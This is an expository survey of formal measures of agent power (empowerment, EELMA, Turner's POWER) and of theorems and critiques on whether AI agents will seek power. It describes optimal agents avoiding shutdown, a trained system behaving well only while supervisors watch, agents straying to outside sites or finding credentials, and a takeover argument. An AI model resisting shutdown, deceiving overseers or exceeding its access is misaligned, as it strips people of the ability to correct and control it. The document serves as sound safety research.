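The occupant of the faulty room should press the first button if she wants outcome 1 and the second if she wants outcome 2, rather than follow the mixture of 60% and 40%. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising policy a device for scoring the state, not a model of what a person will do. Empowerment therefore belongs with the dispositional view of power, since it depends on what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it does there.

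An agent can still use the scores to decide how to act. Usually, it predicts which state each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. It never carries out the action sequences it considered in the calculation. Jung and his co-authors compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty because he can quickly reach either side from there.

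*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this *potential* empowerment from *effective* empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, with every route down open, while one that maximises effective empowerment learns many routes down and takes different ones. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, which is the maximum over all policies. Information measured under one policy therefore gives a lower bound on potential empowerment, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

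### Variants

**Longer sequences.** A single action often reveals little about a position, since an agent in the middle of a room and one just inside the door can both step in any direction. *n-step empowerment* treats each sequence of n actions as if it were one action and looks at the state after the last. Jung and colleagues applied three steps to a standard test problem, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that must collect a passenger and deliver her elsewhere. One move in five goes in a random direction. Across the states they plotted, the effective number of reachable states ranged from about 5 to about 16. Corners scored low and the centre scored high, and a location also gained when a passenger was waiting there or wanted to get out there. Those are the subgoals of the taxi's task, which the calculation did not include. (Part of the gain at the destination comes from a quirk of the simulation,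 which returns the taxi to the centre after each delivery.)

**Limited knowledge.** The basic formula assumes that the agent knows its state. If someone removes the labels from Room A's buttons and connects them at random, each possible wiring still has an empowerment of 1 bit. But for an occupant who can't tell which wiring she has, each button gives either outcome with probability ½, so the capacity of the averaged channel is 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this capacity the context-free version of empowerment. It is never higher than the average empowerment of an agent that knows its state, and the difference measures how much empowerment the agent gains from that knowledge.

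**Continuous worlds.** A robot arm can take infinitely many positions. If its movements were perfectly precise, every command would have a distinct result and every state would get the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise, which they interpret as the limited precision of motors or sensors. They estimate the remaining sums from random samples and, without a model, learn the effects of actions from experience. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) considered this too slow for a working robot and replaced the sampling with neural networks that calculate bell-shaped distributions directly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes another shortcut, which treats actions as small disturbances whose effects are proportional to their size, so that a standard formula for noisy radio channels applies.

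Ordinary n-step empowerment is *open-loop*, meaning that it considers only action sequences fixed in advance. In 2013, Salge and his co-authors expected that letting the agent react along the way would make little difference in most scenarios. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world where it makes a large difference. Random events there can send the agent back to the start, and this becomes more likely the longer the agent follows a fixed sequence in the open centre. Empowerment was therefore highest in a corridor in one corner when computed over fixed sequences, but highest in the centre when computed over policies that respond to the current state.

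Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, replaced the scripts with policies that respond to what the agent has seen so far. In their "Windy Bridge" world, a narrow bridge over deadly water leads from a cramped area to a spacious one, and gusts push the agent sideways. Many scripts end in the water, so open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, and an agent that follows it never crosses. With reactive policies, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. In a second test, a fixed controller pushed the agent down a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, and the agent mixed in moves that raised its empowerment. Both versions of empowerment guided it around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only the reactive version did with a 20% chance of a random move. The researchers designed these small worlds to bring out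 the difference, so the results are weak evidence of how often it matters elsewhere.

Their formula has a flaw, which they acknowledge. It measures how much the actions *and the intermediate observations* together say about the final state, so noise can raise the score. Suppose an agent has only one action, and a coin lands at the first step and stays in view until the end. The first sight of the coin predicts the last one perfectly, so the formula gives 1 bit to an agent that controls nothing. An older proposal by Philippe Capdepuy avoids this by using *directed information*, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts it as the better starting point. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, it adds up what the actions so far reveal about each new state beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

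$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid S_{0:t-1})$$

The coin now contributes 0 bits. However, this form counts different paths to the same destination separately. On the open floor, the 3,125 five-step paths give 11.6 bits, whereas the 61 destinations gave 5.9.

### What empowerment-driven agents do

In 2014, Salge and colleagues simulated a world of blocks and flowing lava in which agents had no goal except to increase their empowerment. The agents usually kept the lava contained, and some dammed it, dug tunnels or built bridges. They also avoided dying, although the program didn't penalise death, because a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment is therefore 0. The agents looked only one step ahead, but the empowerment of each position was calculated over sequences of 15 actions. A bridge greatly increases the number of places an agent can reach, and each block added to it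 raised the agent's empowerment a little.

Another common test is a pendulum with a weak motor. Karl and colleagues found that empowerment is highest when the pendulum is upright and still. From there a small push can send it either way, so an agent that seeks higher empowerment swings the pendulum up and balances it. Engineers usually have to write a reward function to get this behaviour.

Ji and colleagues gave a proof that partly explains such results. In worlds with finitely many states, highly empowered states are central in a precise sense. A state's empowerment in these worlds also sets a lower limit on how well an agent in that state can adapt to a reward it learns about later, provided that the possible rewards don't favour some states over others. This guarantee fails in continuous worlds. It also doesn't help with a task whose goal is in a state with few options, because an empowerment-driven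 agent would avoid that state.

Empowerment may also help agents explore while they learn a task with rare rewards. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) compared three learners on small grid puzzles, with ten training runs each. One received only the task's reward, one a bonus for novelty, and one a bonus based on how much its actions helped to predict what it saw next. In a puzzle with three connected rooms, the learner without a bonus needed 6.7 million steps on average, the novelty learner 330,000 and the empowerment learner 670,000. In a puzzle with a key behind a door, the empowerment learner was fastest, at 210,000 steps compared with 250,000 and 280,000 for the other two. In a third puzzle, the three did not differ significantly until the researchers removed one unusual run, after which the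 novelty learner did best. These results are modest evidence about empowerment, because the bonus was based on a related measure called effective empowerment and was added to the task's reward.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

A language model that browses websites or calls software tools produces text, and two different sentences may describe the same state. Methods that count how often each state follows each action therefore fail. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed EELMA for this case in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They hope to assess how capable an agent is without writing a benchmark task for everything it might do.

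EELMA works from records of what an agent saw and did. A language model turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that paraphrases get similar numbers. Two neural networks, one for the current step and one for later observations, then learn together to pick out the observation that really came later from among decoys taken from other records. They learn to do this both with and without the action, always using the current observation. The estimate is how much the action raises their confidence, averaged over many steps. It measures effective empowerment because it covers only what the agent did.

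In text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where the true empowerment can be calculated, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation with the true values of between 0.80 and 0.94. When the observations were paraphrased, EELMA was off by about 0.05 bits in the grid puzzle, compared with about 0.30 for direct counting. Agents that did not reason step by step before acting had much lower empowerment (for example, 0.09 bits instead of 0.29 in the Tower of Hanoi) and earned less reward.

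They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of mock websites with realistic tasks. On three of the four sites, empowerment rose with reward, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks there required reasoning about prices more than finding pages. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse. The reward is lower for slower successes, which affects these results. OpenAI's o3 completed more of the Reddit tasks than GPT-4o (17% against 14%) but took more steps, and its estimated empowerment was only slightly more than half of GPT-4o's.

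An agent can score high on empowerment without being capable, as happened in two tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 left the mock Reddit for outside sites, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its runs, so it reached many different pages but failed its tasks. On the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, the smallest models scored highest because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. All the models had pass rates of only 3–7% there. On the airline part, where pass rates were around 30%, empowerment and reward both rose with model size. None of the three OpenAI models completed more than 18% of the tasks on any WebArena site, so it is unclear whether the correlations would hold for current agents, which succeed much more often.

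In a further experiment that bears more directly on power, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09, although logging in itself earned no reward. (True mutual information cannot be negative, but this estimate can.) A monitor could therefore use the estimate to flag moments when an agent gains access to something important, without a predefined list of such moments. It could not flag access that an agent has but never uses, so using effective empowerment to measure power commits the exercise fallacy.

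### Cost, horizon and sensors

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as action sequences get longer. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences but about 30 billion fifteen-step sequences. Allowing reactive policies makes the calculation harder still, because each policy must specify an action for every history the agent might see. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complicated continuous worlds. Most large systems instead maximise effective empowerment or something similar. EELMA needs few resources by comparison, adding about 5% to those used to collect the WebArena records, but it omits the maximisation that makes empowerment a measure of potential.

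Calculating empowerment also requires choosing a horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. A short horizon misses anything that takes longer to have an effect, and with a very long one the score may stop distinguishing between states. In a maze of 100 connected squares, for example, an agent with enough time can reach every square from every other, so each scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, call the horizon the essential free parameter of the theory. They found that some systems suggest a natural value. In the stable linear systems they studied, the effects of actions fade over time, so only recent actions make a difference and lengthening the horizon past a certain point adds almost nothing. This does not hold for choices with lasting effects, such as a person's decision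 to train as an electrician.

The choice of sensor matters even more. Empowerment measures only the influence that the agent can perceive. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes this as the options "available and visible" to the agent. So far, the sensor in each room has read the exact outcome number. If it registers only whether the number is odd or even, Room A keeps its 1 bit, but Room B drops to 0 because each of its buttons is equally likely to give an odd or even number. If the sensor instead registers only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), Room A drops to 0 and Room B keeps its 1 bit.

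The ranking of the two rooms therefore depends on which differences the modeller decides to record. Similarly, the red and blue buses count as two options if the sensor detects colour and as one if it doesn't. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* openly treats the sensor as a choice of what the agent seeks to control. Empowerment doesn't require the modeller to list goals, but the choice of sensor partly determines which outcomes matter, as a list of goals would, and it gets less scrutiny. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes comparing machines by their empowerment per joule of energy. Because the result depends on such modelling choices, the paper requires anyone who reports a figure to state the horizon, level of detail and noise used to calculate it.

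## POWER: how well an agent could do across many reward functions

Turner and colleagues include goals explicitly in their formula, rather than leaving them implicit in a choice of sensor. Their measure, POWER, is roughly an average of how well an agent could do across many possible reward functions. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

Turner said on AXRP that the work grew out of a puzzling result. He had earlier penalized AI agents for changing their ability to pursue randomly generated goals, and they had caused fewer side effects. He could not see why random goals should have anything to do with the side effects people care about. So he worked through small examples to see which actions are optimal for many different goals, such as whether staying alive is optimal for most of them.

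### Building the formula

Ana's optimal value of 24.3 measured how well she could do at a single goal, income. To measure her power, one would repeat the calculation for other goals, such as free time or living near her family, and average the results. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, the average optimal value is

$$V^*_{D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

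The agent knows its goal and acts perfectly on it, and only the person measuring is uncertain about the goal. Kreps's formula for menus follows the same order of steps, with tastes in place of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues make two corrections. The total includes the reward for the agent's present state, which the agent receives whatever it does next, so they subtract it. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An income of 2 a year, starting next year, has a discounted total of 198 when γ is 0.99 and 1,998 when γ is 0.999, although the income is the same. They therefore divide by γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The complete definition is

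$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The division turns a total into a weighted average of reward per step, with more weight on earlier steps. Ana's café job, which pays 2 a year, now has a value of 2 for every γ. Training as an electrician has a value of 2.7 when γ is 0.9, but only 1.5 when γ is 0.5, because the lower γ gives more weight to the unpaid first year. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

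### The three rooms

Suppose each outcome in the rooms is a state that lasts forever, and its reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. After the button press, the occupant gets the same reward at every step, so the discount factor doesn't affect POWER. The POWER of a room is the average reward from her best button.

Room C has one button and one outcome, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2.

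In Room A she takes the better of two draws. Both are below x with probability x², so the expected maximum is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

For n guaranteed outcomes, the same calculation gives a score of n/(n + 1). A third button with a guaranteed outcome would raise the score to 3/4 and a fourth to 4/5, so each new option adds less than the last.

In Room B each button is worth the average of two draws. That average is below x with probability 2x² when x is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − 2(1 − x)² when x is larger. The two buttons involve different outcomes, so the probability that both are below x is the square of this, and the expected maximum is

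$$1-\int_0^{1/2}4x^4\,dx-\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1-2(1-x)^2\right)^2dx = 1-\frac{3}{120}-\frac{43}{120}=\frac{37}{60}\approx 0.62$$

Room A therefore scores higher than Room B, whereas the two rooms score the same under both Kreps's average and empowerment. An average of two rewards is seldom close to 1, so choosing the better of two coin tosses is worth less than choosing the better of two certain outcomes.

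### Staying, leaving and coming back

The rooms are over after one press, so they cannot show how POWER treats movement over time. Turner and colleagues compare three states in a small environment, which can be restated as places to live. The first is a cell with no exit. The second is a hut on an island, where the resident can stay in the hut or spend a day on the beach, but the tide sends her back to the hut the next day. The third is a flat near a park, where she can stay in either for as long as she likes. With independent uniform rewards, the cell has a POWER of 1/2 and the flat 2/3, while the hut has

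$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

When γ is close to 0, only tomorrow counts. The islander can spend tomorrow in the better of two places, so the hut scores almost 2/3, as much as the flat. When γ is close to 1, the hut scores only about 7/12, or 0.58, because she can be at the beach only every second day, even if she prefers it. Counting reachable places would give both the hut and the flat a score of 2.

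POWER hardly changes when a patient agent makes a move that it can easily undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, crossing a hallway in one step changes the agent's POWER by at most 0.01, provided it can also return in one step. Large changes come from moves that are slow or impossible to reverse.

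An action *seeks* more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares actions rather than describing a trait of an agent. Agents also give up POWER to achieve their goals. The occupant of Room A has to press a button to get what she wants, but pressing either one lowers her POWER from 2/3 to 1/2 because she can no longer change anything.

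### Which goals count as "most"

All these scores depend on the distribution of rewards. Four distributions give four different pictures of the rooms:

| Rewards of the outcomes | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 37/60 | 1/2 |
| 1 for an outcome picked at random, 0 for the rest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 for outcome 1, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
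| 1 for outcome 3, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Someone who thinks an AI system will have unusual goals could therefore reject any conclusion drawn from uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues answer this objection by considering every distribution together with its *orbit*, the set of distributions produced by permuting the rewards among the states in all possible ways. State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give s′ strictly more than s.

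In a simple example, a corridor forks. The right door opens onto Room A, which offers a choice between outcomes 1 and 2. The left door opens onto a room with one button, which gives outcome 3. The rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The left door is better in the two where outcome 3 gets 0.9, and the right door is better in the other four. The split is the same for any three distinct rewards. In every orbit, the right door is better for at least as many goals as the left door is.

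The same count can compare Rooms A and B. If one outcome has reward 1 and the others 0, each room is better in two of the four arrangements. If the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, Room A is better in 10 of the 12 distinct arrangements. Room B cannot be better in more arrangements than Room A for any reward function, because in at least half of the arrangements the highest reward is on one of Room A's outcomes, and its occupant can get it for certain.

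When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them among the states leaves the distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so a claim about "most" members must hold for that distribution. The theorems also apply when the agent has one known goal, because a distribution can put all its probability on a single reward function. In that case, the results hold for most variants of the goal but may not hold for the goal itself.

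The count's main weakness is that it weights every arrangement equally. Designers don't pick arrangements at random, and swapping the rewards of a sensible goal, such as keeping a floor clean, will usually produce a goal that nobody would write down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find the arrangements that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

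### Copies of options

Their central argument explains why a state with more options comes out ahead in the count. Here, an option is a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of that time multiplied by the state's reward, so nothing else about the policy affects its value.

The islander can either stay in the hut or alternate between the hut and the beach. The resident of the flat can stay in the flat, alternate between the flat and the park, or move to the park for good. Relabeling the hut as the flat and the beach as the park turns the islander's two options into two of the resident's three. In the paper's terms, the flat's options contain a *copy* of the hut's.

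Suppose a distribution D gives the hut more POWER than the flat. Swapping the hut's rewards with the flat's, and the beach's with the park's, produces a distribution D′.

1. Under D′, the resident of the flat can do at least as well as the islander did under D, by following the copies of the islander's options.
2. Under D′, the islander can do no better than the resident of the flat did under D, because her options are now worth what their copies were worth to the resident, who also had a third.
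3. The hut was ahead under D, so the flat is ahead under D′.

Making the same exchange twice restores D, so each distribution in the orbit that favours the hut is paired with a different one that favours the flat. The hut therefore cannot have a majority. No such pairing works in the other direction, because the hut has no counterpart to moving to the park for good.

The same exchange works for actions. Suppose an agent must choose between two regions that it can enter only through this choice, and one region's options include a copy of the other's. Choosing the region with more options is then optimal for most reward distributions, and it also seeks more POWER for most of them. Both results hold for every discount factor. Turner and colleagues apply this to a robot crossing a room with a vase. Leaving the vase intact keeps more options open, because the robot can still break it later but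 cannot repair it once broken. Optimal policies should therefore tend not to break the vase immediately, even though nobody has told the robot that vases matter.

### Patient agents and the off switch

Requiring an exact copy is restrictive because every path in one region needs a counterpart with the same timing in the other, and real environments are seldom so regular. Turner and colleagues relax the requirement for an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Temporary losses don't affect this average, so only the states or cycles of states in which the agent ends up matter. Comparing the sets of these possible endings is therefore enough to predict its behaviour. If one set contains a copy of another and the two don't overlap with the remaining endings, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

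The result about shutdown follows from this. If a reward function makes it optimal to end up in one state where the agent could remain forever, swapping that state's reward with that of another such state makes it optimal to end up in the other. Each reward function that favours a given state therefore has a counterpart that favours a different one, so optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state. If there are 1,000 such states and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that it is optimal to end up in a given one is at most 1 in 1,000.

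For most states this means little, since a robot that tends not to settle in the exact centre of a room may still cross the centre many times. But a robot that cannot switch itself back on cannot pass through being switched off on the way to a better state, so a policy that does not end with the robot switched off must avoid its being switched off at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that such an agent would generally prevent people from deactivating it, if it physically could.

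They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. Suppose a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while going in other directions leaves thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them have nothing to do with eating dots. This conclusion applies only to the immediate death. The other endings include different "game over" screens, each showing where the characters were at the time, so an optimal player might avoid dying now in order to reach a "game over" screen with a higher reward later.

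The example also depends heavily on how the modeller represents shutdown. A single "off" state is one ending among many. If the model instead has a separate state for each way the world might continue after someone switches the robot off, there are many "off" endings, and the modeller has to compare their number and structure with those of the endings the robot could reach by staying on.

### What the theorems assume

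The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that always knows the current state and follows an optimal policy. The environment may be random, but irregular randomness can prevent one set of options from being an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues note that in most real tasks an agent sees only part of the situation, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over.

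They proved less for an agent that is patient but still discounts a little. POWER changes smoothly with the discount factor, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the corresponding link for optimal behaviour to future work. They did not prove that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which remains a conjecture. They also had no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

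Turner later became much more critical of the theorems. In 2023 he added a note to a blog post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems contribute to the case that AI threatens humanity.

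### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is an average of optimal values, but this doesn't guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet with independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

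An example with the same numbers shows how this can happen. A traveller looking for a place to live can go north to a village or northeast to a port. She could settle in the village or take a road from there to the port. She cannot settle in the port, but she can sail from it to either of two islands and settle there. She can reach three places to settle from the village, so its POWER is 3/4, and two from the port, so its POWER is 2/3.

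But she knows which place she wants. One time in three it is the village, and she goes north. Otherwise it is one of the islands, and she goes straight to the port, because a stop in the village would replace a day on her island with a day somewhere she likes less. So for two of her three possible goals she skips the village, even though it gives her more power.

The traveller's choice differs from the fork in the corridor because going north does not close off the islands. At some forks, each choice permanently closes off the other, and the endings on one side contain a copy of those on the other. An agent that maximises average reward tends to choose the larger side at these forks, and that side also tends to have more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

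They also point to a more general reason for the gap. POWER averages how much an agent can achieve, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best. An action that is slightly better than the alternative for two goals out of three and far worse for the third is optimal more often but achieves less on average.

### Agents that don't know the best policy

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) uses a lottery to explain a variant of POWER for imperfect agents, which had also appeared in the appendix to the 2021 paper. Any given person would pick the winning ticket under some policy, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery.

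The variant needs a function, pol, that takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would really follow if it had that goal. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. The value of that policy then replaces the optimal value. For discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, the definition can be written as

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

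If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Turner's main example is an agent whose number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. On the left, half of the actions lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. On the right, one action leads to ending 3, one to ending 4, and all the others to ending 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon discover endings 1, 2 and 5 but will practically never find the two actions that lead to endings 3 and 4.

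With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent's power at the starting state rises as it learns. Before it has learned anything, it acts at random and scores 1/2. Once it can reach endings 1, 2 and 5 on purpose, it scores 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. A perfect agent can also reach endings 3 and 4, and it scores 5/6.

The two versions of the measure also rank left and right differently. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right, where a perfect agent could choose among three endings and would score 3/4, than on the left, where it would score 2/3. An agent that has found only three endings knows just one on the right, where it would score 1/2, so it has more power on the left. Such an agent can gain power by moving to a better state or by learning more about its current state.

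Removing the labels from Room A's buttons lowers the score under this variant, but not under ordinary POWER. An occupant who has to guess can expect the average of the two rewards, so her score falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as in Room C. The variant also allows for choice overload, since an extra option can lower the score.

However, the variant requires much more information than ordinary POWER, which needs only the environment and a distribution of goals. The modeller must also predict what the agent would do for each goal in that distribution, including goals it may never have. If the agent is a computer program, the modeller could in principle give it each goal in turn and observe what it does. For a person, the modeller has to build a model of how she would behave, and errors in that model become errors in her score.

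## Whether agents with unknown goals will seek power

Turner's variant of POWER for imperfect agents depends on what an agent would do for each goal it might have. The argument that AI systems will seek power by default is meant to hold without this knowledge, because it relies on instrumental convergence.

Steve Omohundro put this idea forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Their examples of means that help with most goals include staying alive, keeping one's goals from changing and acquiring resources. Tarsney points out that neither of them said much about power as such, although most of their examples are ways of keeping or gaining it. Joseph Carlsmith later gave power the central place. In Thorstad's restatement, Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

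1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. *(A definition of power can support this premise.)*
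5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If most goals give an agent reason to move to situations where it has more power, premise 4 becomes more plausible. The support is only partial, because the premise concerns power *over* people and the formulas measure power *to* achieve goals. Instrumental convergence is also part of the defence of premise 3, since it would be hard to find useful goals for which power had no value.

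An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad adds that it also matters how far an agent would go to get power. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument reaches premises 5 and 6 only if agents would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

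### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with him dying, getting a cherry or getting an apple, and the player values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 respectively. A player who maximizes value chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the player choose the apple. So every set of values that leads to death has two rearrangements that lead to survival.

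In general, let θ be the settings of a decision procedure, such as the values it gives to endings. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if there are n permutations that each turn any θ favouring A into one favouring B, and no two of them ever produce the same result. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings favouring B as favouring A. In the example, n is 2, so at least two-thirds of the settings with a preference favour survival.

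A procedure can be retargetable without choosing well. One that always picks the worst ending qualifies, because swapping the values changes which ending is worst. So does one that picks at random, since two of the three endings involve survival. A procedure that picks death regardless of its settings is not retargetable.

Counting how many settings favour each behaviour can give opposite predictions, depending on whether the settings give values to *actions* or to *later outcomes*. Suppose four of the player's five possible actions at the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge lead to immediate death. If the settings give values to actions, most favour one of those four. If they give values to later outcomes, most favour staying alive, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the action-based case less worrying, but also less useful to developers,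 who want systems they can direct towards outcomes.

Their main example is whether the player leaves the first room. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left, so most ways of rewarding the final screen favour leaving. But a training method can respond to those rewards only if it can find the way out. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards doesn't change whether it leaves. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably find rewards elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, so a tendency to seek power would appear as capabilities grow. Like the 2021 theorems, however, the analysis still gives every arrangement of the settings equal weight.

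Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly account for what developers do by assuming that the agent learns a goal in training and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. Several goals may meet this condition. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

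Suppose such an agent enters a new situation where it can shut itself down or carry on. Training never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so any assignment of rewards to these states is compatible with its training. If shutting down is best for the agent's goal, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward of any state where it could collect rewards repeatedly, because it collects the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those other states makes carrying on better, because the agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly.

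The swap works for a state s if the agent can visit it often enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1:

$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(s_t=s)>1$$

If the agent needs two steps to reach the state and can then stay there, the sum is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only if γ is above 1/2. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three-quarters of them for three states and 99% for 99 states.

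Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on several assumptions that they would like others to relax. The goal must be equally likely to be any of those compatible with training. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent that loses something at every step may prefer shutdown however the losses are rearranged. The new situation must also be cut off from every state the agent met in training, because swapping the reward of a familiar state could produce a goal that no longer fits the training. The result therefore covers only situations that the training rewards give no information about.

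*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on random goals. It argues that a misaligned system would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind it, including goals that motivate power-seeking. If that is right, trained systems could be more inclined to seek power than systems with random goals. But the argument depends on how training works, which the theorems don't address.

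### What the theorems leave unshown

Thorstad objects that the theorems prove less than the argument needs. The 2021 results about options and shutdown do not show that agents would take resources from others. An agent that most wanted to be off could best achieve its goal by switching itself off, which would disempower nobody. A defender can reply that the theorems support one premise and other arguments must support the others. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair answer about the probability of power-seeking, but it does not address how much power the agent would seek or how much this would harm people.

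Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't account for designers' choices. We want to know what will happen given those choices, but a count of all possible reward functions mostly shows that designers should use some judgement. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by excluding every goal that doesn't fit the training. For situations that training didn't cover, however, they again treat all remaining goals as equally likely.

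Thorstad also objects that the models treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. Current systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. A natural reply is that an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it, and that a utility function can represent sophisticated goals as well as crude ones. Thorstad accepts that agents might lack the motivation to act on moral reasons, but he wants an argument that they will lack it. Such an argument would have to come from premise 3, that alignment is difficult.

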